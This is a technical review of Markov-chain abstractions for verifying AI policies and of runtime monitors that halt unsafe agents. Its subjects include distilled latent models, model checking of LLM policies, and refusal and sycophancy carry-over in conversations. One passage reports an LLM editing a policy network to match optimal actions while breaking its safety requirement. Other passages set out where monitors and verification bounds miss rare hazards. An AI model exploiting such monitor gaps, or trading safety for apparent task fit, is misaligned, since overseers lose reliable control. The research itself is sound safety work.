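| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

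A controller that could tell the requests apart would assist with the first and decline the second, for an average loss of 0.05. If it must treat them alike, its best choice is to decline both, which raises the average loss to 0.31.

Li and Shen calculated this increase for 96 situations involving the model SmolLM2, with two features available. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity using a few active features at a time. Even the best possible controller had an average loss 0.117 higher than one with full information, or 0.108 higher with a second, independently trained autoencoder. Training the controller better can't remove these differences, because merging the states causes them. The models Qwen2.5 and Phi also showed increases when other language models scored the responses.

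Checking merged states in pairs isn't enough, because three states can have no acceptable choice in common even when every pair does. For example, asking or assisting may be acceptable in one state, asking or declining in a second, and declining or assisting in a third. Li and Shen prove that with m possible choices, any conflict can be traced to a group of at most m states, so with three choices it is enough to check pairs and triples. They constructed a triple like the one above, but a retest did not confirm the only candidate they found among natural requests.

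These results don't measure how often a controller would cause harm. The situations were synthetic and involved a single response, and the loss also counted usefulness and factual accuracy. The increases were smaller on the safety ratings alone (0.052 and 0.031). Li and Shen also note that one rare state can rule out a guarantee that holds for every state while adding little to the average loss.

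### What each property requires

Merged states must also have the same safety labels, except in the last row of the table. The table uses p for the highest acceptable probability of harm or of a missed response.

| Property | Exact answer | Useful bound |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is unreachable | Merged states can move to the same coarse states | The diagram includes every possible move |
| Harm within N steps has probability at most p | Probabilistic bisimulation | 1 − (1 − ε)^N well below p, or an interval chain |
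| A response follows a trigger within K steps | Probabilistic bisimulation, with labels for trigger and response | 1 − (1 − ε)^K well below p, checked from every coarse state with the trigger |
| Harm before the run ends has probability at most p | Probabilistic bisimulation | States where harm is impossible kept separate, and ε × average run length well below p |
| Harm at any time in an endless run has probability at most p | Probabilistic bisimulation with exactly known probabilities | An interval chain; a small ε isn't enough |
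| A controller can act safely | Merged states share a best action | Merged states share an action that is acceptable in all of them |

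## Can a trained policy be replaced by a small verified model?

The results in the previous section apply to finite chains. A trained policy is usually a neural network that reacts to continuous measurements such as angles and speeds, so someone must first build a finite chain to check. A probabilistic model checker takes a finite Markov chain or decision process and a formula, and computes the probability that the formula holds by solving equations, without simulating any runs. Two such checkers are PRISM, whose modeling language many researchers use, and Storm, which reads models in the same language.

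A checker's answer applies to the model it is given, which may differ from the trained system. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) therefore calls it essential to know which aspects of a policy's behavior a method preserves before interpreting the method's guarantees.

### Learning a small model from a policy

Delgrange and colleagues, whose label requirement came up in the previous section, train neural networks to build the finite model:

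1. Run the trained policy and record each state, action, reward and next state.
2. Train an encoder, a network that turns each state into a string of bits. Each string is a coarse state, or latent state. Some of the bits simply copy the safety labels, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a latent state.
3. Train other networks to predict the reward and the next latent state from the present latent state and action. These predictions define a small decision process.
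4. Train a new policy that sees only the latent state and imitates the original. This is the distilled policy.
5. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and measure how far off the small model's predictions are.
6. Give the small model and the distilled policy to a model checker.

Steps 2 to 4 happen together. The networks also have to reconstruct the original states from the bits. Otherwise, the encoder could make the next latent state perfectly predictable by giving every state the same bits. Even so, in CartPole, a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the networks ended up using only two latent states when they learned from a uniform sample of past time steps. Drawing more of the sample from rarely used latent states helped prevent this.

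### From measured losses to a bound

Step 5 measures two losses. The reward loss is the average difference between the real reward and the small model's. The transition loss L is based on the difference between the real probabilities of the next latent state and the model's. It is the largest difference in the probability of any event at each step, averaged over all the steps of the distilled policy.

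Suppose we want the probability of reaching a failure state, with a failure after t steps counting as γᵗ of a failure. Let e be the average gap between the real value and the small model's value. The one-step argument from the section on reinforcement learning also works for averages, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the present one. It gives e ≤ γ(L + e), or

e ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

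We can't measure L directly, because each visit to a state shows only one of its possible successors. Delgrange and colleagues use an upper bound instead. At each step, they take 1 minus the probability that the small model assigned to the latent state that came next, and they average the results. About 33,400 steps are enough to measure this bound to within 0.01 with 99.5 percent confidence. However, the bound also counts the system's own randomness as error. If the next latent state depends on a fair coin and the model correctly gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, L is zero but the measured value is 0.5.

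The experiments covered five standard control tasks, with between 512 and 65,536 latent states. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, on average over 30 episodes. The reward loss stayed low, but the measured transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Even with a transition loss of 0.2, the bound exceeds 1 for any γ above 0.83, so it can't limit the error in a probability.

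### A faster version with the same difficulty

The first method trains on a proxy for the two losses. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts the losses themselves into the training objective, using the Wasserstein distance described in the section on reinforcement learning. The newer method distills policies up to ten times faster and also lets the bits of the next latent state depend on one another. If the next state is either 00 or 11, a model that draws each bit independently will also produce 01 and 10, and one of those might be labeled a failure.

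The next table gives their results for γ = 0.99. The bounds come from the formula above. Failure means an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum.

| Task | Latent states | Measured transition loss | Bound on average error | Discounted failure probability in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
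| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |

All of these bounds are far above 1, so they put no limit on the risk of failure. Guaranteeing an average error of 0.01 would require a measured loss of about 0.0001. If the latent transitions are noticeably random, no model can achieve a loss that low, however accurate it is.

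The small models are probably much more accurate than their bounds guarantee. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward that each small model predicts with the reward that the distilled policy earned in the real environment. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 4.3, on a scale from −50 to 50. They don't list a similar comparison for failures, although counting failures in many real runs would provide one.

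The discount also makes the last column easy to misread. A failure after 100 steps counts as 0.37 of a failure, and one after 500 steps as less than 0.01. If every Acrobot failure took 500 steps, a value of 0.002 would mean about a third of the runs failed.

### Which states and which policy does the guarantee cover?

The bound limits an average over the states that the distilled policy visits, so, like the averages in the third section, it can hide a rare hazard. Delgrange and colleagues also prove a bound for any two states with the same bits, but it divides the average by how often each state occurs. In a continuous environment, almost every individual state has probability zero, so this bound is infinite.

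The guarantee also applies only to the distilled policy, so it doesn't hold if a developer verifies the small model but deploys the original network. Deploying the distilled policy avoids this problem, but its slightly different choices may lead to states that the original never visited and for which there are no training data. Delgrange and colleagues suggest training the original policy from random starting states, or letting the distilled policy make some of the choices during data collection. They found it laborious to distill policies that are very sensitive to noise, as in some robot simulations.

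Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid the mismatch by training the policy on latent states from the beginning, so there is no separate original. They also bound the error at the start of an episode, which is usually what a developer wants to know. An episode starts only once per episode length, so the error there can be as large as the average error multiplied by the average length. Their bound is

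L × average episode length / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps, a transition loss of 0.0001 already gives a bound of 1.

They tested the method on an agent that has to cross a large grid while avoiding moving obstacles. A standard deep reinforcement learning method never learned to reach the target. They then divided the grid into rooms, trained a policy for each way out of each room, and used the small models to plan a route. This controller reached the target with high probability, and its observed values were close to the predicted ones. The planner has to remember which room the agent came from, because the best exit can depend on where the agent entered. The coarse state is therefore a pair of rooms. (The walker in the earlier example needed the same kind of information about which side it had entered a pair from.)

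### Checking a language model that has no memory

If the environment is already a finite decision process, we can skip the learned abstraction and query the policy in every state it can reach. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with language models. The paper's tool prompts the language model with a description of the current state, gets an action back, and looks up the possible next states in a PRISM description of the environment. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

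Five small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, were tested on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, a walker on a slippery four-by-four grid must not fall into the water, and a stock trader must not go bankrupt. The table shows the probability of each failure, along with results for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi out of fuel | Walker in water | Trader bankrupt |
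|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the grid is misleading. Its chain has only four states, too few to get from the start to the goal. The counts of states and moves match a policy that always answers "up", which keeps the walker sliding along the top row forever. A formula that required the walker to reach the goal without falling in would have revealed this. In the taxi task, DeepSeek gave an invalid answer in two of its six states. The tool can replace such answers with a default action, which may partly explain the safe result.

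These chains have no aggregation error, because the model's only input is the current state and it keeps nothing between calls. There is no estimation error either, because the PRISM file gives the environment's probabilities and a fixed random seed makes the model's output for a given state the same every time. The only remaining error in Storm's result is a small numerical one.

This exactness requires leaving out most of what makes an agent difficult to analyze. The agent can't use a conversation history, notes or an earlier plan, which most practical agents use. The result is also specific to one prompt, one way of reading the answers and one seed, and a different seed could change the action and therefore the chain. To cover random sampling, the tool would need the probability of each action, which the software running the models did not provide. Finally, someone has to describe the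 environment as a finite model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls the assumption that this can be done faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases" for robots.

Including the whole text in the state would preserve the model's memory, but the number of states would grow very quickly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) limits this growth by following only the most likely tokens at each step and sending the others to a single end state. With three tokens per step, there are up to 59,049 texts after ten steps. If those three tokens have a combined probability of 90 percent at each step, the followed texts account for only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the total probability. The real risk could then be as high as 65 percent even if the computed risk were zero.

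Asking a language model for every action is also slow. DeepSeek took more than four hours to produce a 17-state chain for the grid. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, instead asks a language model to write the weights of a small policy network, which Storm then checks. This is possible because simple rules translate directly into weights. For example, two neurons can test whether a whole number f is at least c, since

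max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c)

is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for three environments, and in all 18 runs the first network achieved the best possible probability of meeting the requirement. The verified system is the small network, so it doesn't matter how the language model arrived at the weights.

Another test required the network to keep a reserve of fuel, and all six runs ended with a network that did. During one run, the language model edited the network to agree more closely with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4 percent, but the network no longer met the safety requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed this. A small model that copies a policy's actions almost perfectly could fail in the same way.

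### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Researchers had earlier tried to build small models of networks with memory. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores information about earlier items in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state is therefore a natural choice for the fine-grained state, and the task is to sort its possible values into a few groups.

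In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract deterministic finite automata from networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Their method uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which one can answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string, which is much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check.

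To answer the second question, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a rough partition of the network's hidden states. If the two classify a string differently, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to build a better one. If the partition is wrong, it needs to be finer. When the two agree, the method accepts the automaton, but this doesn't prove that it matches the network, because both could be wrong about the same string.

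The usual measure of success is the share of test strings on which the automaton and the network give the same answer. This measure can hide systematic failures. Suppose a network correctly recognizes balanced brackets up to a depth of 50. An automaton needs a separate state for each depth, so one that tracks only ten levels will fail on more deeply nested strings. If the test set contains few such strings, the measured agreement will still be close to 100 percent.

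Other researchers turned hidden states into a Markov chain. *DeepCruiser* (2018), a tool for testing recurrent networks, first finds the few directions in which the hidden states vary most. It then lays a grid over these directions to define the coarse states, and uses recorded runs to find the moves between them. DeepStellar, a related tool, also divides the hidden states into intervals, while *DeepSeer* (2023) clusters them and measures how faithful the clusters are. A chain can predict the network's outputs well even when the moves between coarse states aren't Markov, so the memory tests described in the third section are still needed.

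Grids become impractical as the number of directions grows. With ten intervals per direction, three directions give 1,000 cells and ten give 10 billion. Keeping only a few directions avoids this, but the discarded ones may hold information the network uses later. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same exponential growth for methods that extract automata or small decision processes from recurrent policies, and concludes that these methods work only for small networks. *LUNA* (2023), which extends this kind of analysis to language models, suggests focusing on particular properties such as safety or privacy instead of reproducing the whole network.

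### What each method guarantees

| Method | System that the result describes | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned latent model | The distilled policy in the real environment | A measured limit on the average error in its values | The limits so far are too large to be useful for failure probabilities |
| Direct checking of a memoryless policy | The policy with its prompt and seed, in a written model of the environment | The probability is exact, apart from numerical error | No memory, and the real environment may differ from the written one |
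| Automaton or chain extraction | The extracted model | Usually none for the original network beyond the inputs tested | Rare inputs and long memories |

The guarantee matters most when a small model contains no path to failure, because the developer then has nothing to replay on the original network and has to rely on the abstraction. If a latent model or an extracted automaton does contain such a path, the developer can try to reproduce the failure with the original network. A failure that occurs there is real, however poor the small model is.

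## Do language models' reasoning and conversations follow a small Markov chain?

A language model is a Markov chain if the state is its whole context, but that chain is far too large to write down. Researchers have therefore tried chains with two to seven states to describe the turns of a conversation or the steps of written reasoning. Most of these studies assume the Markov property without testing it. One found that the next turn of a conversation depends on more than the last turn. Another found little sign of this longer memory in reasoning, but its tests could easily miss it.

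### Does one answer carry over to the next?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether a behavior in one turn of a conversation tends to recur in the next. They looked at hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinions or doubts). For each of three open models and six sets of questions, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns in which consecutive questions were similar. They labeled the answers automatically, for example by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and fitted a Markov chain with two states, behavior present and behavior absent.

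They measure carry-over by the trace of the transition matrix, which is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. If the previous turn makes no difference, the trace is 1. The trace minus 1 is the difference between the chance of the behavior after a turn that showed it and the chance after a turn that didn't. The average trace was 1.31, so a behavior was on average 31 percentage points more likely if it had just occurred. For refusals, the difference was almost 60 points.

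The table gives the trace under three conditions. The first two columns are averages over the three models. The last column is for Llama-3.1-8B alone and adds up the results of a test in which Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed and varied what happened in the previous turn.

| Behavior and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous turn |
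|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling the questions removed most of the carry-over and brought the average trace down to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on a coherent conversation. But similar questions tend to get similar answers, which is a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of requests on some topics and 20 percent on others, regardless of its earlier answers. If both kinds of topic are equally common and each conversation keeps to one topic, the trace is 1.58, about the same as for the real refusals. The last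 column supports this explanation, because the carry-over for refusals is much smaller when the question is the same. It doesn't disappear, so the previous answer probably has some effect of its own.

### Is the last turn enough?

A trace above 1 shows that the previous turn is informative, but not that earlier turns add no information. Simhi and colleagues tested this separately by comparing runs of turns that all showed a behavior with runs that differed only in that the earliest turn didn't show it. For runs of one turn, the difference in how likely the behavior was on the next turn is the carry-over described above. For runs of two and three turns, the difference was much smaller but still positive. The two-state process therefore depends on turns before the previous one, which a first-order chain doesn't allow.

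Some of this memory could come from labeling errors. In a manual check of 900 answers, 6.5 percent of the labels were wrong. On SORRY-Bench, a refusal follows a refusal 90 percent of the time, and an answer follows an answer 67 percent of the time. If refusals really followed a two-state chain with these probabilities, and 6.5 percent of the labels were flipped at random, a turn labeled as a refusal would be followed by another 84 percent of the time when the turn before it was also labeled as a refusal, and 81 percent of the time when it wasn't. Because the latest label may be wrong, the earlier one gives extra evidence about whether the model actually refused. Labeling errors alone could therefore produce a difference of three or four points at a distance of two turns.

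Unrecorded topics would also create memory. If conversations never changed topic, as in the example above, the turn before last would matter almost as much as the last one (55 points compared with 58). That doesn't fit the sharp drop in the data, but topics that change every few questions could fit it.

The transition matrix for safety behavior depends on the conversation as well as the model. In the coherent SORRY-Bench conversations, a model that had just answered an unsafe request answered the next one 67 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the questions were shuffled. A chain fitted to the coherent conversations would predict about twice the true rate for the shuffled ones, so the coarse states should include the kind of request as well as the kind of answer.

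Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the models' average internal activity when a behavior was present and when it was absent. Larger angles went with larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. However, shuffling the questions removed most of the carry-over while leaving the angles almost unchanged. Two states can therefore be easy to tell apart inside a network even if the system doesn't tend to stay in either of them.

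Only the traces can be measured for commercial models, because their internal activity isn't available. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the hallucination and sycophancy questions.

### Hidden regimes in reasoning

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* takes its coarse states from a model's internal activity instead of its text. It compares four language models with versions of them trained for step-by-step reasoning. For each sentence of reasoning, it records the activity at the last token and compresses it to a short list of numbers. It then fits a switching dynamical system, in which each hidden regime has its own linear rule for predicting the next sentence's numbers from the current ones. Switches between regimes follow a Markov chain. The reasoning models used about five or six regimes on average and stayed in the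 same regime from one sentence to the next about 80 percent of the time.

The regimes improve prediction only modestly. On two sets of math problems, switching between rules explained 3.5 to 6.4 percentage points more of the variance in reasoning models than a single linear rule did. The gain was larger for the original models in all six comparisons, although the paper describes their regimes as less organized.

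The paper tests the Markov property in the two ways described in the third section. The first is a Chapman–Kolmogorov test on two-step moves. Its residual is the size of the difference between the predicted and observed matrices, divided by the size of the observed matrix. The paper compares this residual with the one for shuffled sequences, which are the wrong standard because they have no memory.

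The shuffle comparison can miss longer memory. Suppose two regimes are equally common, and the process stays in its current regime for one step with probability 0.8. A Markov chain would be in its original regime two steps later with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If longer memory makes the true probability 0.75, the residual is 0.125. After shuffling, this probability is 0.5, and comparing the chain's prediction of 0.68 with it gives a residual of 0.36. The process therefore passes easily even though it isn't Markov. This assumes that the shuffled comparison keeps the original one-step matrix. If it calculates both matrices from the shuffled sequence, its expected residual is zero apart from sampling noise, and a smaller residual for the real sequence isn't evidence for or against memory.

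The second test is the BIC comparison, which usually favored a first-order chain over a second-order one for the reasoning models. The strength of this evidence depends on the amount of data. With five regimes, a second-order chain has 100 free probabilities instead of 20. To overcome the penalty for the extra 80, it has to improve prediction by about 0.4 bits per sentence with 1,000 sentences, or 0.05 bits with 10,000. In the second section, the entire memory of the agent that is sometimes careful and sometimes sloppy improved prediction by only about 0.005 bits per step.

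### What if the decoder assumes a Markov chain?

Both tests also depend on regimes that nobody observes directly. The algorithm infers them on the assumption that they follow a Markov chain. If the activity for a sentence fits two regimes about equally well, the algorithm picks the one that makes the sequence more probable under its transition matrix. This can remove brief visits and unusual transitions that would have been evidence against the chain. Decoding errors can also do the opposite and make a memoryless process appear to have memory, as with the mislabeled refusals.

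The paper's controls address only part of this. One control removes a prior meant to encourage regimes to persist, and the results barely change. But in the paper's formula, the prior adds the same amount to the count of every move, so it doesn't favor persistence. Removing it also leaves the Markov assumption in place.

A more informative control is to shuffle the sentences before fitting the model. On grade-school math problems, this reduces the reasoning models' average stay in a regime from between six and eight sentences to between two and three, so the order of the sentences matters. The shuffled stays are still longer than the 1.25 sentences expected from five equally common regimes in random order. Either a few regimes dominate or the decoder produces some of the persistence itself.

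A better test would be to simulate traces from the fitted switching system, decode them with the algorithm used on the real traces, and check whether the real traces have larger residuals than the simulated ones. The simulated regimes would be Markov by construction, and the decoder would distort both sets in the same way.

The measured persistence also depends on how many regimes the analyst allows. The paper proves that with more regimes than really exist, the model can split one of them into copies that fit the data equally well. Moves between the copies then count as changes of regime, which lowers the measured persistence, and no amount of data can reveal the mistake. Merging the copies would give a strongly lumpable partition, so one could look for nearly identical rows before interpreting the regimes.

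To show that the regimes affect behavior, the paper also nudges the original models' activity toward the transitions of the reasoning models. With eight new attempts at each problem, the nudged models solved between 22 and 60 percent of the problems that the original models had failed eight times in a row. The paper treats the success rate without nudging as zero because the original models had already failed these problems. But a model that solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts has a 66 percent chance of failing it eight times in a row, and would then still have a 34 percent chance of solving it in eight new attempts. So some of the improvement may come from trying again.

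A monitor couldn't use these regimes in their current form, because the decoder needs the whole trace, including later sentences. For nudging, the paper instead assigns each moment to the nearest regime center, which gives a different partition from the one it tested.

### Models that assume Markov switching

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) had earlier used a similar switching model with four regimes. They reduced each internal state to 40 numbers, which capture about half of the variance, and fitted the model to about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight language models. On new traces, the switching model explained 68 percent of the variance in the next state, compared with 51 percent for a single linear rule. In a separate comparison, removing only the switching reduced the variance explained from 74 to 58 percent.

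These results are good evidence that there is more than one regime. But Markov switching is an assumption here, and regimes with a longer memory might predict just as well or better. Long memory would be hard to detect in these data anyway, because there are only about four transitions per trace. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed transitions in which the internal state barely moved. The regime probably tends to stay the same in those transitions, so removing them would change the transition probabilities.

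A second experiment, closer to a safety question, inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two older models, Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and followed each for about 50 steps. A version with three regimes (factual, uncertain and misinformed) predicted with 88 and 85 percent accuracy whether the model would end up accepting the false claim, compared with 68 and 65 percent for a recurrent neural network. The misinformation also greatly increased the probability of moving to the misinformed regime, so no single transition matrix can describe traces both with and without such prompts. To cover both, the coarse state would have to record whether such a prompt has appeared.

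The fitted dynamics don't transfer well between language models either. A switching model trained on Llama-2-70B's solutions to math problems explained 73 percent of the variance for Llama on the same task and 65 percent for Llama on a different task, but only 48 percent for Mistral-7B on the original task.

### Clusters that partly measure time

Other researchers sort reasoning steps into clusters and plot the transitions between them as a matrix. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use five clusters for three small models on math, factual and commonsense questions. They find most traces follow similar paths, for example from describing a scenario to evaluating the options to giving an answer. They assume a first-order chain and don't compare its predictions with longer patterns in the data.

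Their clustering method makes some regular order almost inevitable. For each step, they calculate a matrix that describes how the step's token representations vary, and add it to a running total for the trace. They then describe the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of that total. Adding another such matrix can never reduce an eigenvalue, so these numbers rise throughout every trace. The clusters therefore partly measure how much the model has already written, and even a trace of unrelated sentences would tend to move through them in order.

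States that mainly track how many steps have passed are also poor candidates for a Markov chain. If traces spend about the same number of steps in each cluster, the time a trace has already spent in one helps predict when it will leave. The three-state cycle in the third section had the same problem. Clustering each step's own matrix instead of the running total could avoid this, and the step number could be kept as a separate variable if it matters.

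Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, use the same kind of clustering with seven groups, and also assume a first-order chain. They mainly study "reasoning energy", which measures how much the relations between a step's tokens change from one layer of the network to the next. In some clusters, steps from traces that ended in a wrong answer tended to have lower energy than steps from correct traces. This is only a correlation, but it means that steps in the same cluster can have different chances of leading to an error, and that their energy helps predict those chances. A chain for predicting errors should probably divide those clusters by energy.

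### Two histories, one state, different predictions

All these studies have to guess which coarse states are right, but in an experiment with simulated data the right state is known. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) tests whether a language model learns to use it. A limit order book is the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price in a market. Chen and Glasserman simulated a small one with three prices and 756 possible states. Every permitted event was equally likely, so predicting the next event requires only the current state of the book. They then trained networks with about 86 million parameters on the resulting sequences of events.

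The networks learned the rules well. The two trained on random sequences produced valid sequences that reached a given target 95.5 and 98.5 percent of the time. But their predictions depended on how the book had reached its present state. In one example, two histories end with five sell orders at the highest price and two buy orders at the lowest. The predicted total probability of the events that would remove both buy orders is 13 percent after the first history and 75 percent after the second. Under the rules of the simulation, three of the 18 possible events have this effect, so the correct total is 17 percent in both cases.

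Chen and Glasserman report a distance of 0.385 for this example, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure each prediction's distance from the average of the two, so the predictions themselves are 0.77 apart. This example is unusually bad. For the networks trained on random sequences, the average distance from a state's mean prediction was 0.06 to 0.07 for the next event and 0.16 to 0.23 for the next three events together. In larger order books, with up to 41,553 states, the next-event averages were higher, at 0.08 to 0.12.

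The training data don't explain the problem, because a table that counts what followed each state in the same data had a distance close to zero. That table is a small Markov chain and an excellent model of the market, but it would be a poor model of the network trained on that market. Using the environment's state as the coarse state isn't enough to predict what a learned system will do, even when that state contains everything relevant to the task, because the system may react to irrelevant parts of its history.

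The experiment also suggests a test that doesn't need long runs. We can give the model several histories that lead to the same coarse state and compare the probabilities of its next outputs. Large differences mean that the partition has merged contexts with different futures. To find out what the coarse state leaves out, Chen and Glasserman checked which features of the history predicted the errors. For one network, at least one such feature was statistically significant in eight of twelve regressions. For example, a higher share of past buy orders lowered the predicted chance of another buy order. Features like this are natural candidates for an extra label.

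### Do language models keep track of hidden states?

In many settings the current state isn't visible, and we can only assign a probability to each possible state. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states according to a Markov chain and produces visible symbols as it does so. Someone who knows the model's probabilities can calculate a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far. The second section includes this calculation for the agent with careful and sloppy steps, whose probability of being sloppy rose from 0 toward 50 percent after a restart.

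In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models form such beliefs. They gave six open language models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that, a linear formula could recover the correct belief state from the language models' internal activity, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Replacing the belief encoded in this activity with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, so the language models were using the encoded belief to predict.

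The last few tokens may therefore not be enough to serve as coarse states, because two contexts with the same ending can lead to different beliefs. Beliefs are better candidates, since they contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. But they vary continuously, so we have to divide them into ranges. In the careful-and-sloppy example, the risk of harm at the next step is one tenth of the probability that the agent is sloppy. Ten ranges of 5 percentage points would cover beliefs from 0 to 50 percent, and the risk within each range would vary by at most half a percentage point.

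These findings are compatible with the order-book study, which measures something different. Balcells and colleagues mainly ask whether the network's activity contains the right state, while Chen and Glasserman ask whether its predictions depend on anything else. A network's activity can contain the right state even if its predictions also depend on other things. The order-book networks trained on random sequences also did well on a test of whether their activity contained the state of the book. In the belief study, the outputs were less accurate than the internal activity would have allowed. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, they were typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

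So finding a variable inside a network doesn't show that it makes a good coarse state. In the belief study, the researchers also knew the hidden states and could calculate the correct beliefs. In an ordinary conversation, a researcher has to guess what the hidden states might be, for example whether the model is currently working carefully. The researcher can then check the guess with the order-book test, by comparing the model's predictions after different histories that give the same value for the guessed variable.

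## Can a Markov model forecast unsafe behavior by AI agents?

Small Markov chains have given useful warnings of accidents in simulated kitchens and streets, but there is much less evidence that the probabilities behind these warnings are accurate for real agents. The main evidence for the warnings comes from *ProbGuard*, the source of the kitchen example in the first section. *ProbGuard* covers the whole process, from recorded runs to halting an agent before it does harm.

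### From yes-or-no questions to a warning

Wang and colleagues turn the conditions that define the unsafe states into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on. The answers define the coarse state. The designer then removes combinations of answers that can't occur and rules out impossible moves between states, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision. These definitions took about 200 lines of code for household agents and 250 for driving.

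The chain for household agents is fitted with one extra count for every possible move, which can have a large effect on the estimated risk of rare hazards. In the kitchen example, suppose the six exits with the stove on had instead been moves to "stove off". No run would then have ended in the hazard state, but the chain would still give a risk of about 7 percent whenever the stove is on, entirely because of the added counts.

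The model checker PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each coarse state. During a run, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. Computing the probability takes about 430 milliseconds, but looking up a stored value takes less than 50, even with 32 coarse states.

An intervention can halt the agent or re-prompt it. A re-prompt expands the agent's instructions to include the safety rule at stake, the current coarse state, and the risky move with its probability. The agent still chooses its next action.

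### Counting down to a deadline

Some safety rules allow time for a response. One of the driving rules requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The coarse state shows that the car is waiting but not how long it has waited, so Wang and colleagues add a countdown:

1. The countdown is idle until the light is green, the way is clear and the car is stationary. It then starts at 100, with one count for each control cycle of a tenth of a second.
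2. It falls by one for every cycle in which the car stays still.
3. If the car moves, the countdown becomes idle again.
4. If it runs out, the system enters a violation state that it never leaves.

The coarse state and the countdown together form a new, larger state, and breaking the rule now means reaching the violation state. This needs no extra data because the countdown follows fixed rules, but it makes the chain up to 103 times larger. (As defined, the countdown allows one cycle more than the rule does. This matters most for a red-light rule that allows only two cycles.)

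The countdown records how much time is left, but it doesn't make the chain's model of how long the car waits more accurate. If a car always starts after exactly four seconds, or 40 cycles, the fitted chain gives it a 1 in 40 chance of starting in each cycle, and therefore an 8 percent chance of missing a deadline that the real car never misses. After 3.9 seconds, the chain's estimate of this risk has risen to about 21 percent, although the car is about to start.

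### Safer household agents that finish less

The household agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, working on simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues fitted a chain to 30 runs of each task. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, gives the share of runs that would have been unsafe if someone had halted runs at random until the completion rate fell to the same level.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random halting |
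|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.2% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
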